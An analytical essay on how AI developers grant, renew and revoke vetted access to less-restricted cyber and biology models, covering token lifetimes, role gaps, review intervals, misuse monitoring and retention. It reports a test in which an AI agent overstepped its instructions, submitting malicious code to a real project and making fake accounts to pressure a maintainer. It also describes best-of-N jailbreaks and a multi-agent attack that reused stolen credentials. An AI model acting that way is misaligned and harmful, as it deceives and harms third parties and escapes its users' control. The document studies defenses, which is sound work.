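According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, ordinary customers can set a new API key to expire after three hours, a day, seven days, 30 days or a custom period, or set it to never expire. Until December 15, 2026, workspaces of members with Defense Access accept only keys that expire within seven days. From that date, these members may not use static or long-lived keys. Anthropic defines every API key as a static secret, so the rule bans API keys, as the setup instructions state.

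Anthropic's rules for the upper two tiers are inconsistent. Applicants must attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but the Console setup requires them to turn API keys off. The setup rule presumably takes precedence in the Console, because a workspace stays inactive until it complies.

Short-lived tokens replace the keys. In June 2026 Anthropic released Workload Identity Federation, a system for issuing them, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). The system relies on an identity provider, a service the customer already uses to confirm who its users and programs are, such as Microsoft Entra ID or Okta. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, the exchange begins when the identity provider gives the customer's program a signed identity token. The program sends the token to Anthropic, which checks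 the signature and compares the details with rules the customer has set. If they match, Anthropic returns an access token that lets the program act as one named service account, a non-human member of the organization. Anthropic's software library requests a new access token before the old one expires.

Customers can set access tokens to last from 60 seconds to 24 hours. The default is one hour, although the setup wizard fills in ten minutes. An access token can't last more than twice the time left on the identity token used to obtain it, though the minimum is still 60 seconds. For example, with a one-hour setting and five minutes left on the identity token, the access token lasts ten minutes. This limit stops a program from keeping its access to Claude long after the identity token from the company's own systems has expired.

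The change makes some extra work for customers. A nightly scan can break if nobody replaces its seven-day key, and the warning email arrives only one day before the key expires. Tokens remove that chore but require a compatible identity provider and some configuration. A large bank already has both, but an independent researcher may not. People working interactively can instead use Anthropic's login command, which doesn't require a key.

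### What a stolen credential is worth

The value of a stolen credential depends on how long it works and what it can reach. The table shows the longest a thief could use each one if nobody noticed the theft:

| What the thief takes | Longest use |
|---|---|
| API key with no expiry date | Unlimited |
| API key under the seven-day rule | Seven days |
| Access token at the longest setting | 24 hours |
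| Access token at the default setting | One hour |
| Access token at the wizard's setting | Ten minutes |
| A secret that can create identity tokens | As long as that secret works |

A thief who copies a seven-day key at a random moment has three and a half days left to use it on average, compared with half an hour for a default access token. The shorter period helps most with credentials left in old code or log files, where a token would almost certainly have expired before anybody found it. The ban on keys doesn't guarantee such short periods, because a customer can still choose 24-hour tokens.

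An attacker with a prepared list of requests could still get a working exploit in half an hour, and the exploit would keep working after the token expires. Short token lifetimes are most useful against thieves who find a credential late or want to use it for weeks.

Short-lived keys and tokens do little against an intruder who stays inside the customer's systems, because malware on a server can copy each new one as it arrives. Anthropic acknowledges the related weakness that a company may protect its identity provider with a password or cloud key that never expires. A thief who steals that secret can make fresh identity tokens. By default, Anthropic accepts most identity tokens only once, so a copied token is useless after the real program has used it, but this doesn't stop someone who can make new ones.

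A credential's scope matters as much as its lifetime. Someone who steals a key limited to a workspace without the exemption can use the model only with its public safeguards. A key limited to a Defense Access workspace reduces the safeguards for malware analysis but shouldn't unlock exploit development. The riskiest ordinary key is a personal key that works in every workspace its owner can use, because it may also open the exempt workspace. Requiring token-based access for exempt workspaces prevents such a key from opening them.

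OpenAI relies more on where a request comes from. Customers approved for GPT-6 Cyber can still use an API key, but only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key fails from anywhere else. This protects against a leaked key better than a seven-day limit does, but it is less effective against an intruder who can send requests from the customer's own network. Anthropic offers a similar address list as an option. A customer that combined it with ten-minute tokens would be well protected against both the use of stolen credentials from other addresses and thefts that are discovered late.

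Logins need protection too, since a thief who can sign in as an approved user gets that user's access. OpenAI gave individual Daybreak users until October 1, 2026 to register a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. Their accounts also stop accepting passwords and texted codes, which criminals often trick people into handing over. Anthropic already requires login methods that resist such tricks for its upper two tiers, and will require them for Defense Access from December 15.

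### Where the containers leak

The simplest gap is that an exemption on Anthropic's Team plan covers either every member or no one. If eight security engineers share a Team plan with 40 other employees, all 48 get Defense Access. This contradicts Anthropic's advice not to grant access to people who don't do security work, and it creates 40 more accounts worth stealing. The damage is limited because Team plans can't get Red Team or Specialized Access. A company can also avoid the problem by applying from a separate Console account for its security staff, since approval doesn't carry over from one organization's account to another.

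Cloud platforms had a similar gap. In an earlier version of the rules from October 2026, approved access covered all of a customer's workspaces if they used Claude through Anthropic's platforms on Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud. Under the current rules, someone has to turn on the tier for each linked account. This narrows access, but it may make little difference for a company that runs everything through one cloud account.

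Limits set through roles can fail less obviously, because a person can have several roles at once and their permissions add up. According to OpenAI's *RBAC Settings Recommendations for Edu* (2025), a rule that allows something overrides any rule that denies it. Similarly, Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* explains that one role can't take away what another grants.

If a visiting statistician has a "contractors" role with GPT-Rosalind switched off but also belongs to a project group whose role has it switched on, the statistician can use the model. An administrator who checks only the contractors role will see "Off" and reasonably conclude that the statistician has no access.

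Systems commonly add together the permissions from all of a person's roles, so the order of the roles doesn't matter. Leaving a permission off in one role doesn't block it if another role grants it. The safe arrangement is to leave the exemption off in the default role, turn it on in only one custom role, and control who has that role. OpenAI recommends roughly this for GPT-Rosalind and tells administrators to review every role a person has. The review takes longer in ChatGPT than on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, because Anthropic assigns custom roles only to groups, while ChatGPT workspaces can also assign roles directly to people, according to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*.

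Group membership can also change without the AI administrator's involvement. OpenAI's API platform lets companies copy group membership automatically from their identity provider. Someone who manages the company directory can then add a person to the "vaccine team" group to put them on a mailing list, and accidentally give them access to the model.

Under OpenAI's cyber tiers, a workspace's approval can loosen safeguards for a user who lacks that approval. A user with only Daybreak Blue can get fewer refusals on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra if the workspace is approved for Red, but gets standard safeguards on those models in a Blue-only workspace. OpenAI documents this behavior, so it may be a deliberate convenience for companies that have passed the stricter review. For GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI requires Red to be enabled for the request itself.

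OpenAI has partly closed another gap, in how the exemption is requested through the API. Each API request can specify a Daybreak tier. With models older than GPT-6.1 Terra, a request that omits this setting gets the highest tier available to it, but from Terra on it gets standard safeguards. An older program that calls GPT-6 Sol from a project with Daybreak enabled may still be running routine jobs with fewer refusals, although none of its programmers requested this.

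## Expiry dates and re-vetting

If a team is vetted for a vaccine project, its access keeps working after the project ends or another company buys its firm, because the filters and access keys don't depend on either fact. This is stale access, and the simplest remedy is an expiry date.

Developers can set an expiry date, when access stops unless the holder renews it, or schedule a review, in which case access continues unless a reviewer decides to stop it. A legitimate researcher who forgets to renew loses access and will soon complain, but if a reviewer forgets a review, access continues and nobody has a reason to complain. Expiry is therefore safer for the most dangerous grants of access, although it interrupts more honest work.

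Neither method guarantees re-vetting, which means checking that the holder still qualifies. A renewal can involve a thorough second review of the application or just a click on a "Renew" button.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program

On August 27, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants in its access program for life-science professionals. It didn't state in the announcement how long access would last.

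Press reports in September described two kinds of grant. The standard grant covers a whole team and comes up for renewal every year. The high-risk grant covers a single project, comes up for renewal every six months, and removes the blocks on life-science requests. These intervals come from the press, not from Anthropic's August announcement, so details such as a grace period remain uncertain.

If the reports are right, Anthropic gives the most permissive access for the shortest time. This is sensible because a stale high-risk grant could do more damage per day than a stale standard one. When a grant is for a project, the reviewer can also ask a definite question, such as whether the work described in the application is still going on. Teams rarely finish the way projects do, so the reviewer of a standard grant has to ask vaguer questions, such as whether the team still does the same kind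 of research.

How much a renewal achieves depends on what the holder has to submit, and the August announcement doesn't cover that either. The weakest renewal would require the team only to confirm that nothing has changed. A stronger one would require a current list of users, proof that the institution still approves the work, and a short account of what the team used the model for. Anthropic could check that account against the prompts if it had kept them.

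The program is too new to have a record of renewals. Participants who joined in August 2026 would reach six months around February 2027 and one year in August 2027. Until then, nobody can know how often Anthropic refuses renewals, which would be the best sign of whether it re-vets participants.

Scientists could confuse these terms with another one-year offer in the same announcement. Anthropic opened 10,000 seats for researchers on Claude subscriptions that are free or discounted for one year. The head of a lab at an academic or nonprofit institution verifies once and can then add the lab's researchers. The one-year limit applies only to the price, and a subscription doesn't lift any of the biology blocks.

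### Cyber access with no published end date

Anthropic's current help page for the Cyber Verification Program lists no expiry or renewal date for any tier. The approval email Anthropic sent one member in September 2026 had no end date either. In its Claude Console instructions, Anthropic tells administrators to make sure the grant is set to "Active" but gives no date when that status would lapse. The terms that members accept in the application portal could set a time limit privately. The seven-day limit on API keys doesn't end a member's access, because the member can create a new key when one expires.

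Anthropic relies instead on its power to intervene. In October, it told members that it "may review, narrow, or withdraw a grant", without naming any condition. By December, it had changed the wording to say that it may do so at any time, in its sole discretion, "if we see activity that violates our policies". Read literally, the newer wording covers misuse but not a firm that has stopped doing security work, so it gives such a firm no reason to expect a review. The terms that members accept may give Anthropic wider powers.

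Anthropic chose not to require everyone to be vetted again in the October reorganization, though it would have been a natural occasion to do so. Members of Project Glasswing and the older cyber program kept their access under the same terms, and Anthropic moved them to the relevant new tier without a new application. Glasswing members, who went into Specialized Access, needed no reapproval "for current models".

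A developer could also limit how long access lasts by checking each holder again whenever a stronger model appears. For most members, though, access extends to each new model without another check.

The lack of an expiry date has probably done little harm so far, but the problem will grow as approvals age. Anthropic opened its two earlier programs in about April, so the oldest approvals are about eight months old in December, and a yearly renewal rule wouldn't have applied to them yet.

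Some of the evidence behind those approvals will soon be out of date. A small penetration-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with public information about its services, a business registration at least one year old, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a statement of work, test report or client reference from the last 12 months. If one of those two testers resigns, the firm no longer meets the standard. If it finds no new clients for a year, its latest reference is also too old. An in-house team has to name its leader and give its approximate headcount, and both can change within months.

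Anthropic requires fresh evidence when someone applies but describes no later check of it, so an approved applicant apparently never has to provide proof again. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days with better proof. Members can't edit an application after submitting it, and the help page gives no procedure for reporting that the team leader has left.

Re-vetting these members could take little work. Anthropic asks applicants for links that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry or a certification directory. Anthropic doesn't describe a system for rechecking them, but software could revisit the links every month and alert a reviewer when an accreditation disappears. Members wouldn't have to do anything unless something had changed.

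Its software rechecks the customer's keys and seat numbers, but a firm that stopped doing security testing last spring could still pass both checks.

### Reporting changes to OpenAI

OpenAI's published terms for cyber and biology access also have no expiry date. The cyber addendum requires customers to report any material change to the information in their application for as long as they use the program, and the biology terms contain almost the same clause.

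The clause makes it a material breach of the contract not to report that "any information" has changed or is no longer complete, although its opening sentence concerns "material changes". The person who signs also promises to report any of this immediately in writing. A cautious customer would therefore report even a new contact person. OpenAI probably doesn't want to hear about every new telephone number, but the broad wording makes it hard for a customer to excuse its silence by calling a change minor.

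Suppose a university lab gets biology access for work on influenza vaccines, then moves to a different virus and reports the change. OpenAI may ask for new documents, such as the institution's approval for the new work, and can make continued access depend on them. It can also add conditions or suspend access in the meantime. This could all happen within days, whereas a yearly renewal might not reveal the change for another 11 months.

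The reporting duty is weak because OpenAI learns of the change only if the lab reports it. The professor who signed the form may have moved to another university, and the successor may never have read it. A dishonest holder will deliberately keep quiet. Even an honest one has little incentive to report, since doing so can lead to questions or a suspension, while silence has no consequences unless OpenAI finds out. For the duty to work, OpenAI needs a real chance of detecting unreported changes.

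OpenAI can re-vet any customer at any time. Biology applicants must be willing to supply further documents "throughout the access period", and both addenda allow OpenAI to demand new evidence or assurances as a condition of continued access. But OpenAI doesn't commit to re-vetting customers on any particular date, so those who attract no attention may never face a second check.

Customers do some of the regular checking. OpenAI's biology form asks them to attest to controls against insider misuse, and gives "periodic access reviews" as an example. They also attest that a named person oversees access to the program, and that they will tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorized access. A university is the right party to review the list of users because it knows better than OpenAI who still works in a lab, but it is a poor judge of whether it still deserves the exemption.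 The form also doesn't set an interval for the reviews, so a customer that checks the list every three years could arguably attest to periodic reviews.

### How much access is stale between reviews

A simple model shows how much the interval matters. Suppose that every holder qualifies on the day of a review, and that holders then cease to qualify at a constant rate of *r* a year. The chance that a given holder still qualifies after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), so the chance that the access is stale is 1 − e^(−*rt*). Reviews take place every *T* years. Averaging the stale share over the whole period gives:

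average stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

The table uses a rate of 0.15, at which about 14% of holders stop qualifying within a year. The rate is illustrative and doesn't come from data on any AI program.

| Time between reviews | Average share of the period in which access is stale | Chance that access is stale just before the review |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3.7% | 7.2% |
| One year | 7.1% | 13.9% |
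| Three years | 19.5% | 36.2% |
| Five years | 29.6% | 52.8% |

For short periods, the average stale share is close to *rT*/2, so halving the review interval roughly halves the stale access. Without reviews or reporting, the stale share keeps rising, and at the same rate, more than half of the holders approved today would no longer qualify in five years.

The rate at which the work covered by a grant ends matters as much as the interval between reviews. A pharmaceutical company's vaccine department may go on for decades, while a research project may last a year. If projects end at a rate of one a year, access reviewed every six months is stale 21% of the time, compared with 7.1% for teams that end at the lower rate and are reviewed yearly. The reported six-month term for high-risk grants therefore doesn't by itself make them stale less often than standard grants. Someone also has to end the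 grant when the project ends.

More frequent reviews take more time from the developer's staff and from the researchers who fill in the forms. Let *c* be the burden of one review and *h* the expected harm from a full year of stale access, in the same units. The yearly total of burden and expected harm is then about *c*/*T* + *hrT*/2, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*hr*). Because of the square root, access that is four times as harmful when stale should be reviewed twice as often, if the other numbers stay the same. The reported six-month and one-year terms also differ by a factor of two, although nothing suggests that Anthropic used a formula. Nobody has a good estimate of *h* for a biology exemption, so the equation is more useful for comparing two grants than for choosing an exact date.

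Gaps in access while researchers wait for renewal may harm them most. Anthropic aims to decide applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, but Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. If access lapsed during a two-week renewal, a holder on a yearly term would lose about 4% of the year. A holder on a six-month term would lose about 8%, more than twice the average stale share shown in the table for six-month reviews.

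Developers can avoid most of this loss by accepting renewals early and leaving access on while they decide. Holders would then lose access only if they missed the deadline or failed the review. Anthropic similarly lets members keep Defense Access while it considers them for a higher tier.

### Renewal in older regimes

Governments and research agencies faced the same problem long before AI developers did. They settled on very different periods.

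The United States restricts work with "select agents", which are dangerous pathogens and toxins such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. Under federal regulations as of 2025, a person who needs access must pass an FBI security risk assessment, and the approval lasts at most three years. The limit was five years until 2012. A laboratory that ends someone's access must immediately tell the regulator and give the reason.

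Three years seems long compared with the six months reported for Anthropic's high-risk grants. But the FBI checks mainly for things like criminal charges and convictions, which are fairly rare among microbiologists, so *r* is probably well below 0.15. The regulator also doesn't have to wait for the next assessment to learn that someone has left. And a pathogen is kept in a locked room that colleagues can watch, whereas someone can use an AI exemption alone from a laptop.

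The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, requires renewal more often. Scientists apply to use individual-level genetic data from its controlled database, dbGaP, in a research project they describe. As of 2025, approval lasted one year, after which the scientist had to either renew the project with a report on the work or close it and destroy the data.

This is the closest of the older regimes to the reported life-science grants, and it is a reasonable model for renewal requirements. The researcher reports what the project has done with the data, including any publications and any breach of the rules. An AI developer could ask for the same kind of report on how a model was used. The developer would have an advantage over NIH, which hands over copies of the data and has to trust the researcher to delete them. The developer can cut off access to the model,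 although it can't take back answers the researcher has already saved.

The US government has largely stopped relying on scheduled re-examinations for security clearances. Investigators traditionally re-examined people with Top Secret clearance every five years and people with Secret clearance every ten. At a rate of 0.15 per year, a ten-year period would leave access stale 48% of the time. The real rate is surely much lower, but the government also has less tolerance for mistakes.

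Aaron Alexis received a Secret clearance in 2008. Police arrested him later that year and again in 2010, between investigations, but neither arrest led to a new review of the clearance. In September 2013, while working for a Navy contractor, he entered the Washington Navy Yard with a valid pass and killed 12 people.

The government has since moved to continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert an investigator when something new appears. In October 2021 the Defense Department announced that it had enrolled all its clearance holders, more than three million people. With continuous vetting, an arrest can prompt a review within days.

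Continuous vetting still misses anything that leaves no record. In 2023, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member who had posted classified documents in an online chat group. The Air Force's inspector general later found that people in Teixeira's unit had noticed suspicious behavior and deliberately left some of it unreported, which database checks couldn't make up for. An AI developer is better placed because it can usually see how a holder uses the access, as well as what public records show about them.

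### When a review becomes routine approval

The figures in the table assume that every review catches every stale grant, but reviewers miss some. A manager who gets a list of 200 names and permissions, most of them fine, may approve the whole list without reading it.

In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Pooya Jaferian, Hootan Rashtian and Konstantin Beznosov (2014) interviewed people who deal with company access reviews. The difficulties included the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of the reviews and human error. Reviewers also needed to know about each user's job and why the user had received access, which a list of permissions doesn't show. The researchers then built an interface that showed more of this context and tested it with 340 participants against two existing designs. It made reviews more efficient in five of seven tasks, but improved accuracy in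 only one and reduced it in another. The experiment suggests that a better interface can save reviewers time, but gives little reason to expect it to reduce errors.

Reviewers may be even more likely to miss a stale grant when stale grants are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people look for target objects in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff screen luggage. People missed about 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Reading a list of grants is a different task, so these rates don't apply to it. But if the same tendency holds, very frequent reviews could be partly self-defeating, because each would contain fewer stale grants and reviewers would miss a larger share of them.

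The results change considerably if reviews miss stale grants. Suppose each yearly review catches a random half of the stale grants, and a new, qualified holder takes the place of each one removed. With *r* at 0.15, about 18.5% of access would be stale in the long run, almost as much as the 19.5% under a perfect review every three years. Frequent box-ticking is therefore not necessarily safer than a rare but careful check.

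When reviewers are inattentive, an expiry date helps only if renewal takes some effort. If holders have to write a page about their project, those who no longer need access will often let it lapse, and the developer doesn't have to work out who they are. If renewal takes one click, they will probably renew. The effort doesn't stop a determined attacker, who has more reason than anyone to fill in the form well.

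Checks that respond to events reduce the number of stale grants a reviewer has to find. Suppose customers promptly report 80% of the changes that end a holder's eligibility, and the developer acts at once. Only the other 20% produce stale access, so the averages in the table shrink to a fifth. A yearly review would leave about 1.4% stale. A review every three years would leave about 3.9%, which is still better than a yearly review without reporting. The 80% figure is again an illustration, and it is optimistic because customers have to remember to report changes.

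Reporting without a scheduled review is weaker because unreported cases accumulate. Under the same assumptions, about 7% of the original holders would have stale access after three years and nearly 11% after five. These holders would include the people with the most to hide. OpenAI's published terms resemble this arrangement, except that OpenAI may also make checks at its own discretion. A yearly expiry date would limit how long an unreported change could go unnoticed, and customers who had reported everything promptly would have little to add when they renewed.

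## Revocation after signs of misuse

Expiry dates and reviews mostly deal with holders who no longer qualify. But a holder who still qualifies can abuse the access, and the developer may then revoke it, ending the grant early. Before that, someone has to notice a sign of misuse, find out whether the misuse is real and choose a response. These steps are harder with vetted users than with the public, because the developer has already allowed vetted users to do things that look like abuse.

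### Where the first sign comes from

Automated monitoring has the broadest coverage. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it can look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. The software flags any such pattern it finds.

A person may then read the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff can't by default read the business conversations it stores for its strongest models, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, the software has flagged it. A tamper-proof log records each time they do. Customers need that protection because a penetration tester's conversations may describe unpatched holes in a client's network.

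Customers know things that the developer can't see, such as which tests their teams have scheduled this week, so OpenAI requires them to report trouble. Its biology terms set a 24-hour deadline for reporting misuse, unauthorized access or any violation of the terms. Suspicion of unauthorized access is enough, so a university can't wait until its own investigation ends. It is unclear when the 24 hours begin. Read literally, the clause might start them at the incident itself, which the university may discover weeks later, but OpenAI presumably means from when somebody at the university learns of the incident or suspects it.

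OpenAI's cyber terms require the customer to give notice "immediately" once it knows or reasonably suspects that someone has used the access for an unapproved purpose. A fixed deadline of 24 hours sounds less strict but is easier to enforce, because both sides can tell when it has passed.

Under either duty, a company that reports one rogue employee risks having OpenAI suspend its whole team. Customers would report more readily if OpenAI promised leniency for prompt reporting, but its terms contain no such promise. The biology terms do ask customers to attest that they have internal reporting channels, such as anonymous reporting. A lab technician can then raise a concern about a supervisor without going through that supervisor.

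Outsiders can sometimes tell a developer whether the target agreed to the test, which the developer can't determine from prompts. A company that has just suffered a break-in, for example, knows that it never hired the testers. But such tips usually arrive after the damage is done, and a competitor could send a false one.

The last kind of sign is a false statement in the application. OpenAI treats false or misleading information as a material breach of contract in both its cyber and its biology terms. This gives it another ground for revoking access when it suspects misuse but can't prove it. It is much easier to prove that a certificate is forged or that a client doesn't exist than that an employee wanted an exploit for a crime. The clause doesn't require intent to deceive, though, so an honest mistake on the form could also count.

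### Why permitted work hides abuse

Exempting vetted penetration testers from a classifier's blocks also makes their misuse harder to detect, because exploits are part of their ordinary work. A developer could keep the classifier running in the background and record what it would have blocked, but it would constantly flag a red team's legitimate work.

How well monitoring works depends on who is misusing the access. A thief with a stolen key will probably behave differently from its owner, by working at odd hours or asking about unfamiliar targets. Anthropic has seen thefts of business customers' credentials and considers them difficult to detect without watching for abnormal behavior. A dishonest employee is harder to spot, because much of what the employee does is real work. A front company set up to obtain the exemption is the hardest to spot, because it has no honest period to compare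 with and its traffic may look the same throughout.

A flag can also lead a provider to blame the wrong party, because AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions. During a UK AI Security Institute test with cyber safeguards off in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The anonymous commentator claudenews (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is trying to be both safer and more usable* that Anthropic had tightened its requirements for partners after incidents in model testing, but didn't name the institute, so it is unclear whether the institute's own access terms changed.

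Removing a user makes little sense when the user gave a lawful instruction and the agent went beyond it. To tell whether the user or the agent was responsible, the developer needs to see the instruction, so it has to store the conversation.

### What zero data retention removes

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. In a "best-of-N" jailbreak, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Any single version may look like an odd question, but together they are obviously an attack. Larger operations also spread out their work. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

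For this reason, Anthropic made storage a condition of access. Since June 9, 2026, it has required that prompts and answers be kept for 30 days for Mythos-class models, including the public Fable versions, on every platform that offers them. The requirement also covers everyone in Anthropic's cyber program, apart from the exempt organizations mentioned earlier.

Under the older form of zero data retention, software can still screen each request as it arrives, and Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers. If the software flags a chat or session, Anthropic may keep its contents for up to two years, according to the company's *API and data retention*.

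Records of the customer's unflagged requests disappear, so if the 200th request reveals a pattern, nobody can go back and review the first 199. This can also hurt innocent users. Suppose a tester explains on Monday that a hospital has authorized a test of its login system, and asks on Tuesday, in a new session, how to get past the login. A reviewer who has only Tuesday's flagged session won't see the authorization, so the request will look like an attack on the hospital.

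Thirty days is also a fairly short retention period. If an attacker spreads a project over three months, no more than a third of the conversations are in storage at once, unless the software flags some of them. If a victim reports a break-in six weeks later, the unflagged conversations that led to it may already be gone. A longer period would help in such cases, but it would also create a larger store of exploits and client secrets for someone to steal.

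### Amazon Bedrock and logs held by the customer

Amazon Bedrock keeps stored conversations inside Amazon's systems, and most of its customers can't join Anthropic's cyber program because those conversations don't get human review. Customers on Google's Agent Platform can take part, but they must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. Anthropic describes no equivalent setting for Bedrock.

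The exception for Bedrock customers exempt from data retention is a little strange, because it admits customers whose conversations nobody stores, while customers willing to store theirs can't join. Anthropic presumably trusts the exempt customers more because it approved each exemption, but it doesn't explain this on its help page.

Anthropic announced its longer-term answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September 2026. It designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Many of these customers had found it hard to use models that required data retention. Some work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and they wanted their own trained staff to do any human review.

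The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account and can encrypt them with its own keys. Automated software analyzes a rolling window of this traffic and creates a "Safety Case" when it detects a possible threat. The Safety Case contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects it and investigates. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read the conversations. On Bedrock, Amazon operates the safeguards, and the data never leaves its environment.

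As of late November, the system was in public beta and available on Bedrock, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic's help page for the cyber program still says that Bedrock customers can apply once the system is available. Both could be true if Anthropic is waiting for general release before it admits new members this way. A Bedrock customer in the beta would have to ask whether they can apply yet.

The beta also has practical limits. Under the system, Anthropic's batch service, which processes large sets of requests together, doesn't accept new batches, and Anthropic's hosted agents don't run. A security team that scans thousands of files overnight would have to reorganize that work.

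OpenAI is developing something similar. In August 2026, it was testing "Private Safety Processing" with early customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The main difference is who learns about a problem:

| Arrangement | Who holds the conversations | Can software compare many requests? | Who receives the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
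| Anthropic, 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Yes | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, older zero data retention | Nobody, unless flagged | No | Anthropic, for single requests or sessions |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Yes | The customer |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI with the customer's encryption keys | Yes | OpenAI, without the prompts or answers |

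For revocation, it matters most who receives the warning. If a bank employee misuses the exemption, warning the bank is probably better than warning Anthropic, because the bank can check the employee's assignments and has a strong incentive to act. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the bank has to provide the staff for this. But if the customer is a front company, the warning goes to the people responsible for the misuse.

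Anthropic doesn't say whether it learns how many Safety Cases a customer has received or what the customer did about them. It would need at least that information to know when to withdraw access. OpenAI's design seems better suited to revocation, since even a signal that contains no prompts lets OpenAI start asking questions. Anthropic could get much of the same benefit by requiring members of the cyber program to report how they resolved each serious case.

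### Most flags point to honest users

Misusers are rare among people who have passed vetting, so even a good detector can flag mostly honest users. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 exempt users are misusing their access, and that a detector catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. It would flag nine misusers and about 100 honest users, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

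In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that are misusing access, *s* the share of misusers that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

These numbers are invented, and neither company publishes real ones for its vetted users. For a red team's account, a false-flag rate of 1% may even be optimistic, since so much of the permitted work resembles an attack. The rate makes a large difference:

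| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 5% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

False alarms also add up. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts each month, and each month's errors are independent, it will flag about 1,135 of the honest accounts at least once in a year. A developer that removed every flagged member would lose more than a tenth of its honest members each year.

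A second check by human reviewers helps a great deal. Suppose they confirm 90% of the true flags and clear 95% of the false ones. About eight misusers and five honest users remain, so 62% of the confirmed cases are right, but more than a third of the people still under suspicion are innocent. This is why a platform without human review is a problem for such a program, and why Anthropic wants the customer's staff to review flags where its own staff can't.

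Combining signals can work even better. If one in four outside tips about a member is true, and the detector has independently flagged the same member, the chance of misuse rises to about 97%. The signals must be independent, because a tip from someone who only heard about the flag adds no new evidence.

### Choosing a response

A developer that could only ignore a misuse flag or remove the user would often make the wrong choice, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both given themselves more options. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn a user or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI may demand documents from a vetted user, add conditions to their access, suspend or end it without a refund, and go to court.

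For most of the 109 flagged accounts in the example, the developer should first ask the customer about the flagged activity. A penetration tester can send the contract page where the client authorized the test, which may settle the matter within an hour. Asking also works well against credential theft, because the real customer learns that somebody else is using the account. The developer should send the question to the customer's security contact, since a message to the affected account might reach only the thief.

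Questioning a guilty user warns them, and they may delete evidence or hurry to finish an attack. A determined front company can also forge a contract. If the answer is unconvincing, the developer can narrow the grant while it investigates. For instance, Anthropic might move a firm from Red Team Access to Defense Access. The firm's analysts could keep studying malware, but its testers would lose most help with exploits. Neither developer publishes how it narrows access.

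A suspension stops all exempt work, so it needs a stronger reason. The decision should depend on the possible harm as well as the likelihood of misuse. If the developer suspends all 109 accounts straight away, it interrupts about 11 honest users for every misuser it stops. This is worthwhile if stopping one misuser prevents more than 11 times the harm that a suspension does to one honest user. A day's suspension during what looks like an attack on a hospital could easily meet that test, but a month's suspension over some suspicious questions about an old software flaw probably wouldn't.

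The developer shouldn't always start with the mildest response and work up. In an emergency, it can suspend access first and question the customer the same day. The suspension helps only if it cuts off every access key and open session, which depends partly on how the customer has set up its accounts.

Permanent removal suits cases where the evidence has held up under a proper check, and some breaches that are easy to prove, such as a forged accreditation or a security firm selling an exempt service to customers without approval. Vetting makes removal harder to evade than an ordinary ban. A banned member of the public may be able to open another account with a new email address, which Anthropic forbids but can't always detect. A removed company would also need a new business registration and new credentials to pass the checks again.

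The developer must also decide whom to remove. If one of 75 testers at a firm attacks a stranger's network, the developer could remove that person and let the other 74 keep their access. This is fair if the firm reported the tester, but too lenient if the firm ignored several warnings. OpenAI makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials, which allows OpenAI to remove either the tester or the whole firm. Anthropic bases its general warnings to API customers on thresholds of violations across the entire account, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. If the same method applies to exempt traffic, one careless team could cause trouble for colleagues who have never used the exemption.

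### Discretion, reasons and appeals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reserved nearly complete freedom to decide when to revoke access. OpenAI may take "any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion" to protect the safety, security and integrity of its services "or its business". The phrase "or its business" is broad enough for OpenAI to end access without any misuse, and would presumably cover compliance with a government order. Anthropic ties its clause for the cyber program to policy violations, but its general Usage Policy lets it act as soon as it suspects one, so a member can't insist on proof.

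The published appeal routes are for ordinary accounts. Users banned by Anthropic can log in and fill out a form, and members of an organization that it has put on hold can click a button to request a review. Anthropic warns that replies are slower than usual and gives no deadline. OpenAI emails users a notice with an appeal link and tells them to look there for the reason. It asks people who appeal to explain their activity and why they think the decision was a mistake.

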